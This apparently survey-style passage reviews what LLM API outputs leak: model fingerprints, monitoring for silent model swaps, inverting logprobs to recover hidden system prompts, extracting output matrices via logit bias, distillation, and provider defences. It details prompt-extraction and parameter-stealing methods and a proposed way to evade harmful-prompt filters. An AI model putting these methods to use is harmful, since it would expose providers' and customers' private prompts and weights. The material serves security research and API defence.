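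Other fingerprints occur naturally. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives models the same 250 prompts and compares the 20 tokens each model ranks highest for each prompt. The similarity score is the number of tokens two lists share, divided by the number of different tokens across both. The standard version reads the tokens from a layer near the end of the network, which requires access to the weights. A version that uses only the top five output tokens still scored pairs of models from the same family higher than pairs from different families 87 per cent of the time.

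This fingerprint survives extensive retraining. For five models that DeepSeek had made by further training open models, the true parent ranked first among 33 candidates once and second, behind a close relative, four times. Compressing a model's weights to 4 bits left a similarity of 0.82 to 0.85 with the original, barely above the 0.81 between the ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B. The score is also poor evidence of copying, because models trained separately on identical data averaged 0.48, higher than the 0.39 average between fine-tuned models and their parents.

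Fingerprints based on writing style are also less reliable when a cheaper model takes over a conversation that another model began. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that the substitute tends to continue in the first model's style. When Anthropic's Haiku replaced the larger Sonnet mid-conversation, a classifier's detection rate fell from 87 to 54 per cent. Earlier text can't hide a geometric signature in this way, because it doesn't change the last layer.

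If an auditor suspects that a provider has swapped models without notice, a signature gives the clearest answer, provided the API returns enough data to check it. Tracing a modified copy to its origin requires a fingerprint, which gives a less certain answer.

### Monitoring real services

All published tests of the three geometric signatures used open models. Researchers have monitored commercial services with simpler statistics that need few or no logprobs.

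*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and requests one token with its top logprobs. It averages each token's logprob within each of two groups of answers, then takes the mean difference between the two sets of averages. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, it shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates the difference each time. In tests on open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, while a method that compares generated text would cost $146.

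The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (separately served models) from ten providers for more than four months. They flagged a change only when the difference between two consecutive 24-hour periods was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of these changes affected models with published weights. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change.

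No provider confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks didn't answer the researchers' questions, while Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. A subspace test could narrow down the cause, but these endpoints return only 5 to 20 logprobs. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned any logprobs.

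For the rest, Chauvin's team developed B3IT, which needs only the chosen token. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. At a low temperature T, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the difference between their logits. If T is 0.01 and an update moves Δ from 0 to 0.02, the leading token's share rises from 50 to 88 per cent. At T = 1, it would rise only to 50.5 per cent.

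To find such prompts, the auditor sends many random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services tested. The auditor then samples the selected prompts again later and compares the frequencies of the answers. Chauvin and colleagues ran B3IT on 131 endpoints serving 78 models from 34 providers and found suitable prompts for most of the endpoints. On open models with known changes, B3IT performed about as well as methods that use logprobs, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest method that uses only text. Like logprob tracking, it can detect that a service has changed but can't determine how.

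## Recovering hidden prompts and imitating whole models from output distributions

The last layer determines which outputs a model can produce, and the prompt and all the earlier layers affect which of those it does produce. Researchers have therefore tried to recover hidden prompts from outputs and to train copies of whole models on those outputs.

### Reconstructing a prompt from one distribution

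Many services place a hidden system message before the user's text. In 2023, Morris and colleagues asked whether next-token probabilities reveal such messages. They began by replacing one word with a synonym in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts and comparing the model's predictions at later positions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives most weight to differences in likely tokens, shrank with distance from the replaced word. But many bits of the stored probabilities still differed, so the probabilities of unlikely tokens held information about the original word.

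A single output is more than large enough to encode a short prompt, but decoding the prompt is difficult. Choosing 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 960 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds about 65,000 bits.

To recover hidden prompts, the team trained a second network, the inverter, based on T5, an open model with 222 million parameters that converts one sequence into another. They split the 32,000 logprobs from Llama 2 7B into 42 blocks of up to 768 numbers. A small network converts each block into a vector, which T5 processes as if it represented a word. The training data came from a collection of 2.33 million prompts of up to 64 tokens each.

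The inverter recovered 27 per cent of unseen prompts exactly from the base version of Llama 2 and 23 per cent from the chat version. Many of the other reconstructions were close. For example, it reconstructed a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as a similar question about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. An inverter trained on sampled text from the chat version recovered no prompt exactly.

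Simply asking for the prompt sometimes worked better. The best of 20 handwritten requests recovered 36.5 per cent of prompts from the base model, although the team chose that request after seeing the results. None of the requests recovered an exact prompt from the chat version, which was instructed to keep the prompt secret.

The inverter performed poorly unless it received almost the whole distribution. However, the rank argument implies that about 4,097 of Llama 2's 32,000 logprobs normally determine all the others. Much of the full distribution is therefore redundant, and a better representation could omit it.

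### Compressing a sequence of distributions

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* uses this redundancy to give the inverter several generation steps instead of one. Nazir's team subtracts the logprob of a reference token r from those of d other tokens. If wᵢ is token i's row in the output matrix W, each difference is

log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

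This gives d linear functions of the hidden state h. If they are independent, they contain all the information in the full distribution, and the attacker doesn't need to know W. The attacker must use the same tokens for every prompt so that the inverter always receives the hidden state in the same coordinates.

The choice of tokens affects whether the hidden states can be recovered. In the toy model with four tokens, take token 4 as the reference. For the logits (1, 2, 3, 0) and (2, 1, 3, 3), tokens 1 and 3 give the differences (1, 3) and (−1, 0), which are enough to recover both hidden states. Tokens 1 and 2 give (1, 2) and (−1, −2), where the second number is always twice the first, so half of the information is missing. The team reduces this risk by using d + 100 randomly chosen tokens.

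The team takes gpt-3.5-turbo's width to be about 4,600, so the method needs roughly that many logprobs per step instead of 100,277. An attacker can therefore read 21 steps with fewer logprobs than one full distribution requires.

The table shows the percentage of prompts that each method recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat. The last two columns give results for types of prompt absent from the training data.

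| Method | Unseen instructions | Code requests | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris's inverter, one distribution | 17.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| The same, tuned for Llama 2 Chat | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| O2P, which reads only generated text | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| Compressed, one step | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Compressed, 16 steps | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| Compressed, trained on 32 steps and tested on 64 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

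With one step, compression roughly matched or beat the original untuned design, which supports the claim that it loses nothing important. The large gains came from reading more steps. As a model answers, it often repeats or paraphrases its prompt, so later steps reveal words that the first one didn't. In one example, the inverter could recover "afraid" once the model had written "fear". The increase from 17 to 60 per cent on code requests, which the paper's abstract highlights, is relative to O2P. That comparison changes both the inverter and the kind of output it reads, so it doesn't isolate what the logprobs contribute.

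Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert. With 32 steps, the inverter recovered 33 per cent of unseen instructions and 22 per cent of code requests. The team suspects this is because the model had more thorough safety and instruction training.

### System messages and unfamiliar models

System messages are the main target of such attacks, but they proved much harder to recover than ordinary prompts. On two collections of real system messages, the inverter scored 38 and 34 out of 100 for word overlap (token F1), compared with 89 on unseen instructions. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44. O2P scored 48 and 36 after similar training, but these scores are only loosely comparable because its target was GPT-3.5 instead of Llama 2 Chat.

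Nazir's team also tried the inverter on models it hadn't been trained on. When the vocabularies differ, the method uses least squares to find the Llama 2 hidden state that best reproduces the logprobs of the shared tokens, then feeds the inverter the output that hidden state would give. On Mistral 7B Instruct, which shares about 24,000 tokens with Llama 2, the inverter's overlap score on unseen instructions was 38, compared with 61 for O2P. Even on the larger Llama 2 13B, the new inverter beat the older logprob method on only two of the three test sets. The team suspects that the inverter relies on details specific to the model it was trained on.

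An attacker would therefore probably need a new inverter for each target. The training data for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would contain about 150 billion logprobs, from two million prompts with 16 steps each and 4,600 logprobs per step. The published savings apply to each attack after this training. All the logprob experiments used open models, so they show what distributions reveal but don't demonstrate a practical attack on a commercial service.

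### Low rank across prompts and continuations

The compression works separately at each step, but Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a further regularity that connects predictions across whole continuations. They build a matrix with one row for each opening text (a history) and one column for each pair of a continuation (a future) and a possible next token. Each entry is the centred logit of that token after the history followed by the future.

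If the only future is the empty text, the extended matrix is the matrix of next-token logits, with rank at most d. With m futures, the last layer limits the rank only to md, because the model computes a new hidden state for every combination of history and future. Suppose a model has d = 1, and its hidden state is 1 when history i is followed by future i and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 histories and 1,000 futures, the extended matrix has rank 1,000, although the logit matrix for any single future has rank 1.

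Real models were far more regular than this. The team tested small versions of OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba, with up to 10,000 histories and futures, keeping 50 tokens per future. The singular values fell gradually, with no sudden drop like the one that reveals a model's width. For OLMo-7b, the i-th value was roughly proportional to i^(−0.54). The exponent matters because if the values decay faster than i^(−0.5), a fixed rank can achieve a given relative error however large the matrix grows. For an untrained OLMo-1b, the decay was only i^(−0.37), so the regularity comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

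### Generating text through unrelated prompts

Low rank means that the row for one history is approximately a weighted sum of other rows. Golowich and colleagues used this to continue a target prompt without sending it to the model during generation:

1. Collect 40,000 other histories and 10,000 futures, and find weights that make the combined rows match the target's row.
2. Send each of the 40,000 histories to the model, followed by whatever text has been generated so far.
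3. Add up the resulting logits using the weights, sample the next token, and repeat.

In the harder test, the team shuffled tokens among all the histories and, separately, among all the futures, so that both became nonsense. The method still predicted OLMo-1b's output distributions more closely than an earlier checkpoint of the model did. For a prompt about a radio station in Stuart, Oklahoma, two of the three published continuations mentioned Tulsa. The regularity across longer futures was essential, because weights fitted only to next-token logits worked for the first token but produced text that soon lost its connection to the prompt.

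The team suggests this might bypass filters that look for harmful prompts, but didn't test it. Step 1 requires the target's logits after each of the 10,000 futures, so the harmful prompt would reach a filter before generation began. The team hopes an attacker could avoid this by calculating the weights on another model, since different models share much of this structure. Even then, a 15-token continuation would take 600,000 queries.

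### What the learning guarantee assumes

The regularity also suggests a way to learn an entire model. Golowich's team proves that a model whose extended matrix has exactly rank d is equivalent to a simple machine with a state of d numbers. Each new token multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the token and its position, and a softmax layer turns the state into probabilities. A learner that can request the full logits after any text can closely approximate this machine with a polynomial number of queries.

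Real models have only approximately low rank. For this case, the guarantee in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* requires the error of the best rank-d approximation to fall as fast as 1/d^C for a sufficiently large constant C. On OLMo2-1b, the same team measured a decay of about 1/d^0.1, which means that halving the error requires a rank about 1,000 times as large. This decay is too slow for the theorem to cover the model on which the team tested its assumption. In a small demonstration, a simplified version of the algorithm learned from TinyStories-8M, a model of children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy wrote readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

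### Training a copy on outputs

Distillation is the established way to imitate a model. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) distinguishes token-level distillation, which matches the teacher's distribution at each step, from sequence-level distillation, which uses the teacher's complete answers. For the token-level version, the developer minimises the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q, averaged over positions:

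KL(p‖q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + … + pᵥ log(pᵥ/qᵥ)

A sampled answer contains one token per position, while the distribution also gives the probability of every alternative. Estimating a token probability of 0.3 to within about 0.01 takes roughly 2,100 samples, whereas a single logprob gives it directly. Logits therefore provide a much richer training signal per position.

This doesn't always make them more useful. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on school mathematics, which raised its accuracy on the GSM8K test from 4.0 to 44.6 per cent. They then tried to transfer this private skill to a student that started from the same base model:

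| Teacher output used for training | Share of the skill recovered |
|---|---|
| Top-k logits on the questions | 12% |
| Full logits on the questions | 56% |
| Generated solutions | 96% |

The student trained on full logits closed 99 per cent of the gap to the teacher's distributions, as measured by KL divergence, but gained only about half of the skill. However, the logits came from positions within the questions, while the generated solutions showed the student how to reason. Because the experiment compared different texts as well as different kinds of output, it doesn't show what logits collected along the solutions would add. It does show that a student can learn nearly all of a narrow skill from text alone, at least when it starts from the teacher's base model.

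Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, also found that the content of the teacher's answers matters. They removed parts of Qwen3-32B and retrained the smaller models to classify financial headlines. Training on answers that included the teacher's reasoning helped these models regain general knowledge they had lost. Training on labels alone didn't, and training on labels with logits made them lose more.

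### What parameter recovery adds to distillation

*DistillGuard* (2026) argues that distillation is a more practical threat than recovering parameters, because it requires only standard fine-tuning tools and no knowledge of the target's architecture. This argument is convincing when the goal is to copy a model's abilities. The hidden states that the output matrix reveals are a linear function of the logits, so a student that already matches the full logits would learn nothing new from them.

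Even the teacher's true internal states add little to what a student learns from its logits. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026), a student trained to match logits scored 59.9 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 65.9 per cent on GSM8K. Also matching the teacher's hidden states raised the scores to 60.6 and 67.5 per cent. When the student matched only an intermediate layer's states, the scores fell to about 28 and 4 per cent.

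Knowing the output subspace reduces the number of API calls needed to collect a full distribution. But a model with a width of 4,096 would still require 1,024 calls per distribution, so distilling from a million positions would take about a billion calls. A thousand ordinary answers of 1,000 tokens each would supply the same amount of text. A competitor would therefore have little reason to recover parameters first, unless the API already returned long lists of logprobs.

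The comparison with distillation can't be used to judge the risk to hidden prompts. Copying a model's abilities doesn't reveal a customer's system message, and an inverter can exploit the low dimension of the outputs without recovering the output matrix.

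## Choosing what an API returns: defences and their costs

Carlini and colleagues had a working proof of concept in November 2023 and notified every provider they knew to be vulnerable in December. They also notified several popular services that weren't vulnerable to their method, in case a variant worked against them. After the customary 90 days, Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic's API needed no change because it had never offered logit bias.

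The published measurements cover only OpenAI's models. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, according to Carlini and colleagues, but only OpenAI gave advance permission for a test. During the 90 days, Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same leak and used it on gpt-3.5-turbo. Carlini's team cites this as evidence that malicious users would probably have discovered the method even if no one had published it.

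Both providers responded by limiting the combination of logprobs and logit bias. In OpenAI's version, a bias still changes which token the service picks, but it no longer affects the returned logprobs. Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack is ten times cheaper when a user can combine the two options. The difference can be larger for a customer who pays by the token. Without logprobs, their best search takes 3.7 calls per logit, and each call to gpt-3.5-turbo used at least nine tokens, so one logit takes about 33 tokens. With logprobs, it took 2.25 tokens, or 0.45 when the user read ten positions per call. The fix made each logit 15 to 74 times as expensive. At those rates, the $800 measurement of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would have cost between $12,000 and $59,000, and the $1 measurement of ada less than $100.

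### What providers offered by 2026

The available options now depend on the model as well as the provider. OpenAI's chat API reference, *Create chat completion*, states that parameter support can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. The table lists observations of individual services and programs, each with its date.

| Date | Service or software | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Before 3 March 2024 | OpenAI | Top 5 logprobs; logit bias on up to 300 tokens, which also changed the logprobs |
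| From 3 March 2024 | OpenAI | Logit bias changes only the choice of token |
| March 2024 | Anthropic | No logit bias |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, eight models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 | Top 20 logprobs |
| April 2026 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | Top 20 logprobs |
| April 2026 | Newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | No logprobs |
| April 2026 | Cohere | Logprob of each generated token only |
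| October 2026 | vLLM 0.10.2, SGLang 0.5.3.post2 and llama.cpp | Logit bias |

The entries for April 2026 come from the number-format tests by Zhang and colleagues, and those for October 2026 from Chen and Gong. In June 2026, Finlayson and colleagues described access to token probabilities as increasingly rare, presumably because providers want to stop people from stealing parameters and recovering hidden prompts.

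The last row covers software that anyone can use to host a model, so the host decides which options its customers get. An unmodified open model's width and output matrix are already public, so the host doesn't need to protect them. The host may still want to protect a hidden prompt or a private fine-tuned version of the last layer.

### Removing or restricting logit bias

Removing logit bias is the simplest defence. It prevents the reference-token method, the binary searches and the recovery of the logits' absolute level. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues considered it effective because nobody knew how to recover full outputs without a bias. Ellis and colleagues have since estimated widths without a bias, but only roughly and at great expense. An API that returned long token rankings would also reveal an approximate output matrix.

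If an API removed logit bias, customers would lose a useful control. Carlini and colleagues list research that uses it to keep outputs within fixed constraints, or to imitate fine-tuning by shifting a model's behaviour.

A provider that removes logit bias also has to consider its other sampling options. Carlini's team warns that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings could leak logits through repeated queries. For example, a token whose logit is 10.8 below the top token's is about 49,000 times less likely at a temperature of one, but only about 220 times less likely at a temperature of two. At a temperature of ten, it would appear about a third as often as the top token, so a user could estimate the gap by counting. The user would have to multiply the logarithm of the observed ratio by ten, which would also multiply its error by ten. A top-k setting restricts sampling to the k most likely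 tokens. Raising it from k to k + 1 allows exactly one new token to appear, so a user could work out the ranking with enough queries.

### Replacing logit bias with a block-list

Carlini's team also suggests replacing logit bias with a list of tokens that the model must not produce. Customers could still ban tokens but could no longer make them more likely. The team expects this to prevent its attack.

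That is only true if the API calculates its logprobs as though there were no ban. Suppose the API removes the banned tokens first and then returns the logprobs of the two most likely remaining tokens. For the toy model's logits (1, 2, 3, 0), a user would see:

| Banned tokens | Returned tokens | Logprobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 2 | −0.44, −1.44 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | −0.41, −1.41 | 1 |
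| 3 and 2 | 1 and 4 | −0.31, −1.31 | 1 |

Each answer shares one token with the previous answer. That token serves as the reference, so adding up the gaps gives all the logits relative to the top token. With top-5 logprobs and a list of unlimited length, this takes v/4 calls, the same as the reference-token method.

A limit on the length of the list helps, because the user can then reach only the most likely tokens, which are different for every prompt. But banning any single token, t, still raises the logprob of the top token from y to y′, and the probability of t follows from

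p = 1 − exp(y − y′)

This is the bias-of-minus-one method with an infinitely negative bias, and it is similarly imprecise for unlikely tokens. The provider can prevent both calculations by returning logprobs that ignore the ban, but the user can still find the top-ranked tokens by banning tokens repeatedly.

### Forbidding bias and logprobs together

Third, Carlini's team proposes rejecting any request that asks for both logit bias and logprobs. OpenAI had set a precedent in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with echo, an option that returned the prompt's tokens, but still allowed each one separately.

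This preserves most ordinary uses. A developer can ban a word in one request and read the model's confidence in another, but can't see the probabilities that result from the ban. OpenAI's actual change is slightly more permissive, since a request can still include both options.

The more permissive version must also withhold the chosen token's logprob when that token is outside the top k. Otherwise, a user could force any token with a large bias and read its unbiased logprob directly. Recovering a full output this way would take v calls, far fewer than the searches need.

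Both versions still allow the searches over logit biases, as does hiding logprobs altogether. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on these searches being inefficient. They pointed out that this protection weakens once someone recovers and publishes the output subspace, because further outputs then become much cheaper to obtain.

### Limiting and detecting queries

Measuring a width of d takes more than d logits per prompt, so Carlini and colleagues suggest limiting the number of biased calls for any one prompt. They set the limit at one fifth of some chosen width, because a call returns at most five logprobs. For a chosen width of 4,096, the limit is 819 calls, which return at most 4,095 logits.

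According to the paper, this limit prevents an observer from learning that a model's width is equal to or smaller than the chosen one, but an observer could still learn a smaller width. With 4,095 logits per prompt, the singular values for a 2,048-wide model would drop clearly after position 2,048. The limit protects only models of the chosen width or wider, so a provider with one limit for all its models has to base it on the narrowest. For a width of 1,024, the limit would be 204 calls. Few ordinary customers would reach it, since it only counts biased calls that repeat the same prompt.

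The team describes other drawbacks. The limit must not depend on the model's true width, or it would reveal that width. The provider has to keep a record of every customer's queries. To stop one person from using many accounts, it also has to pool these records, which creates a privacy risk.

Calls that generate several tokens complicate the counting. On an interface that continues the user's text, an observer can get logits for the text "A x x" by submitting it, or by submitting "A x" or "A" and forcing the model to add the missing x's. If the provider counts only submitted prompts, the observer gets three allowances for the same text. To prevent this, the provider needs to count calls by the full text that precedes each generated token.

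A less restrictive approach is to look for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of calls that repeat a prompt but bias different tokens each time. Carlini's team mentions earlier detectors for model stealing and for adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), but notes that these are often vulnerable to attack themselves. Detection also has to stop every attacker, because one who evades it can share the recovered subspace. An attacker who spread 40 million calls over 1,000 accounts would make only 40,000 from each.

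### Adding noise to the logits

A provider can add random noise to the logits before calculating the probabilities. The noise has to be the same whenever someone sends the same prompt. Otherwise, a user could repeat the prompt and average the results, and 100 repetitions would reduce the noise to a tenth of its original size. The provider could generate consistent noise from the prompt and a secret key.

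Carlini and colleagues simulated consistent noise on logits they had already recovered from GPT-2 and from OpenAI's ada and babbage. They added Gaussian noise of different strengths, extracted the output matrix again and measured its error against the true matrix for GPT-2, and against the matrix extracted without noise for ada and babbage. More noise, they write, makes extraction harder but the outputs less useful. Their test measured only the error in the matrix, so it doesn't show how much noise customers would tolerate, and they recommend no particular level.

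By a rough calculation, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each logit produces singular values of up to about 9 in a measurement with 2,100 prompts and 2,100 tokens. These would hide any smaller real component, so the observer might underestimate the model's width or see no clear drop in the singular values. The same noise typically changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by about 15 per cent. It would also sometimes change the token chosen at a temperature of zero, when the two highest logits are close.

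Quantisation didn't hinder the team's width measurement on LLaMA 7B, so it may not replace the need to add such noise deliberately. The team attributes this result to quantisation's small effect on the model's outputs, which also makes it attractive.

### Changing the last layer

All the defences so far leave the softmax bottleneck in place. Carlini's team proposes removing it by splitting the last layer in two. The first part would turn the hidden state into a vector of length t, and the second would produce the v logits, with a nonlinear function between them. If t is larger than v, the logits are no longer confined to a small subspace.

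The second matrix has v rows and t columns, and because t is greater than v, it has more than v² entries. For a vocabulary of 100,000, that is over ten billion parameters, compared with about 410 million in an ordinary output matrix with a width of 4,096. A smaller t would need fewer parameters, but an observer could then measure t and recover the second matrix up to the usual ambiguity, although the nonlinear function would still hide the true width.

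Finlayson and colleagues point to existing models that avoid the bottleneck by processing text as individual bytes, including ByT5, MegaByte and MambaByte. Since a byte has only 256 possible values, the vocabulary is much smaller than the width, and the outputs can fill the whole space. An observer would learn only that the width is at least as large as the vocabulary. They consider this the most expensive defence because the provider has to train a new model, but they expect it to solve other problems with large token vocabularies too.

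### Making a model look wider

A provider can also mislead the observer without retraining. Carlini and colleagues add extra columns to the output matrix, at right angles to the original ones, and append the same number of random values to the hidden state. If W′ contains the extra columns and z the random values, the output becomes

logits = Wh + W′z

The extra columns must be small enough to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged, but large enough for their singular values to look real. When the team added 256 columns to GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, the measured width was 1,024.

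The paper doesn't specify whether z changes when a user repeats a prompt. If z changed, an observer with access to full logits could send the same prompt twice and subtract one output from the other. Wh would cancel, leaving only a combination of the extra columns. A few hundred of these differences would reveal all the false directions, which the observer could then remove. On an API that returns five logprobs at a time, a changing z would also give each group of logits different noise, so the assembled vectors wouldn't lie in a 1,024-dimensional subspace. The deception therefore works best if z is fixed for each prompt.

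Customers lose very little accuracy, but an honest auditor measures the same false width as an attacker. The measured subspace still contains the model's true output subspace, although the observer doesn't know which of the measured directions belong to it.

### Moderate rankings and an earlier subtraction

In 2026, Finlayson and colleagues proposed that an API return the k most likely tokens in order, without their probabilities, so that customers could identify the model without learning its output matrix. Rankings of moderate length (roughly 370 to 16,000 tokens for Pythia-70m) are long enough to rule out a closely related model but too short for the team's attack on the output matrix to work well.

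Setting k to the model's width, the team's cautious choice, would reveal the width. A provider could avoid this by choosing another value within the range, such as 1,000 for Pythia-70m, but it would first have to find that range by testing its own model.

Rankings of this length take up far more space than the text. With a vocabulary of about 100,000, each token ID takes 17 bits, so a ranking of 4,096 tokens needs 8.7 kilobytes at every position. An answer of 1,000 tokens would come with 8.7 megabytes of rankings. A provider could send less data by returning a ranking for only one position on request, which is enough for an identity check. Customers who want to know how confident the model is would still need probabilities.

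Chen and Gong propose hiding the logits' absolute level by subtracting the highest logit before adding any bias. This has almost no effect on customers. In their tests with random biases, the changes in probability, added up over all tokens, never exceeded 0.000001. In October 2026, they were still preparing to notify the developers of vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp.

### Matching the defence to the aim

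These defences protect different things, so a provider first has to decide what to keep private and what to let customers check.

| Provider's aim | Suitable choice | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logit bias but make the width hard to measure | Logprobs that ignore the bias, and a limit on biased calls per prompt | Evading the limit through several accounts, unless the provider pools its records |
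| Reveal as little as possible about the last layer | No logprobs, logit bias, block-list or long rankings, and a cap on temperature | Rough estimates of size from response times |
| Conceal the width without removing any options | Extra dimensions, with fixed noise for each prompt | Recovering a larger subspace that contains the true one |
| Protect hidden prompts | Far fewer logprobs than the width, unaffected by bias | Reconstructing prompts from generated text |
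| Let customers detect changes | Top 5 to 20 logprobs, unaffected by bias | Reading the number format |
| Let customers identify the model | Rankings of moderate length | Recovering a rough output matrix, if the rankings are too long |
| Hide the logits' absolute level | Subtracting the maximum before adding the bias | Measuring the gaps between logits |

None of these choices prevents distillation, because a competitor can train a model on the generated text alone.

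### The dispute over closing the leak

Carlini and colleagues consider the leak a security vulnerability. They see no immediate practical use for the last layer, but they worry that later research might extend the attack. They also see a more general lesson in the way logprobs and logit bias, two options that seemed harmless, created a vulnerability when combined. In their blog post, they conclude that providers should design APIs with security in mind.

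Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers might want to keep the leak. Customers could use it to audit providers, and a recognisable signature would help providers establish a model's identity and gain customers' trust. The team considered the possible harm small because, although cheaper full outputs would help people who copy models or recover hidden prompts, those threats already existed.

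Later research has weakened both sides of that calculation. In 2025, Nazir and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the 2024 paper, used the low dimension of the outputs to recover more than twice as many unseen instructions from Llama 2 Chat as the best earlier logprob method they tested. So efficiency matters more for hidden prompts than the 2024 paper suggested, at least on open models. The benefits are also less certain because a typical API returns too few logprobs to check a geometric signature.

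Much of the disagreement disappears if a provider considers logprobs alone separately from logprobs combined with logit bias. There is a strong case for blocking the combination, because doing so makes the attack much more expensive and takes little away from ordinary customers. The leak alone doesn't justify removing logprobs altogether, because twenty logprobs per position, without logit bias, are far too few to show the output subspace directly or to recover hidden prompts with the method of Nazir's team.

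Researchers lose several tools when a provider removes even these 20 values. Checking a model for changes becomes much more expensive, although the B3IT method limits the increase because it needs only the chosen tokens. The test that identifies a model's number format from its logprobs has no known replacement. Researchers also can no longer estimate a model's width from sampled tokens.

Blocking the combination of bias and logprobs also hinders research. Finlayson and colleagues mention a text generation method that uses the output subspace to identify tokens whose true probability can't be zero, and so avoids choosing tokens that should never appear. The method requires knowing the model's subspace, which someone has to recover through the API if the model is hosted.

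A provider could keep some of these uses possible by giving approved auditors more detailed outputs than ordinary customers receive. But customers would then depend on the provider's choice of auditors, whereas the checks that Finlayson's team described in 2024 needed only the provider's normal API.
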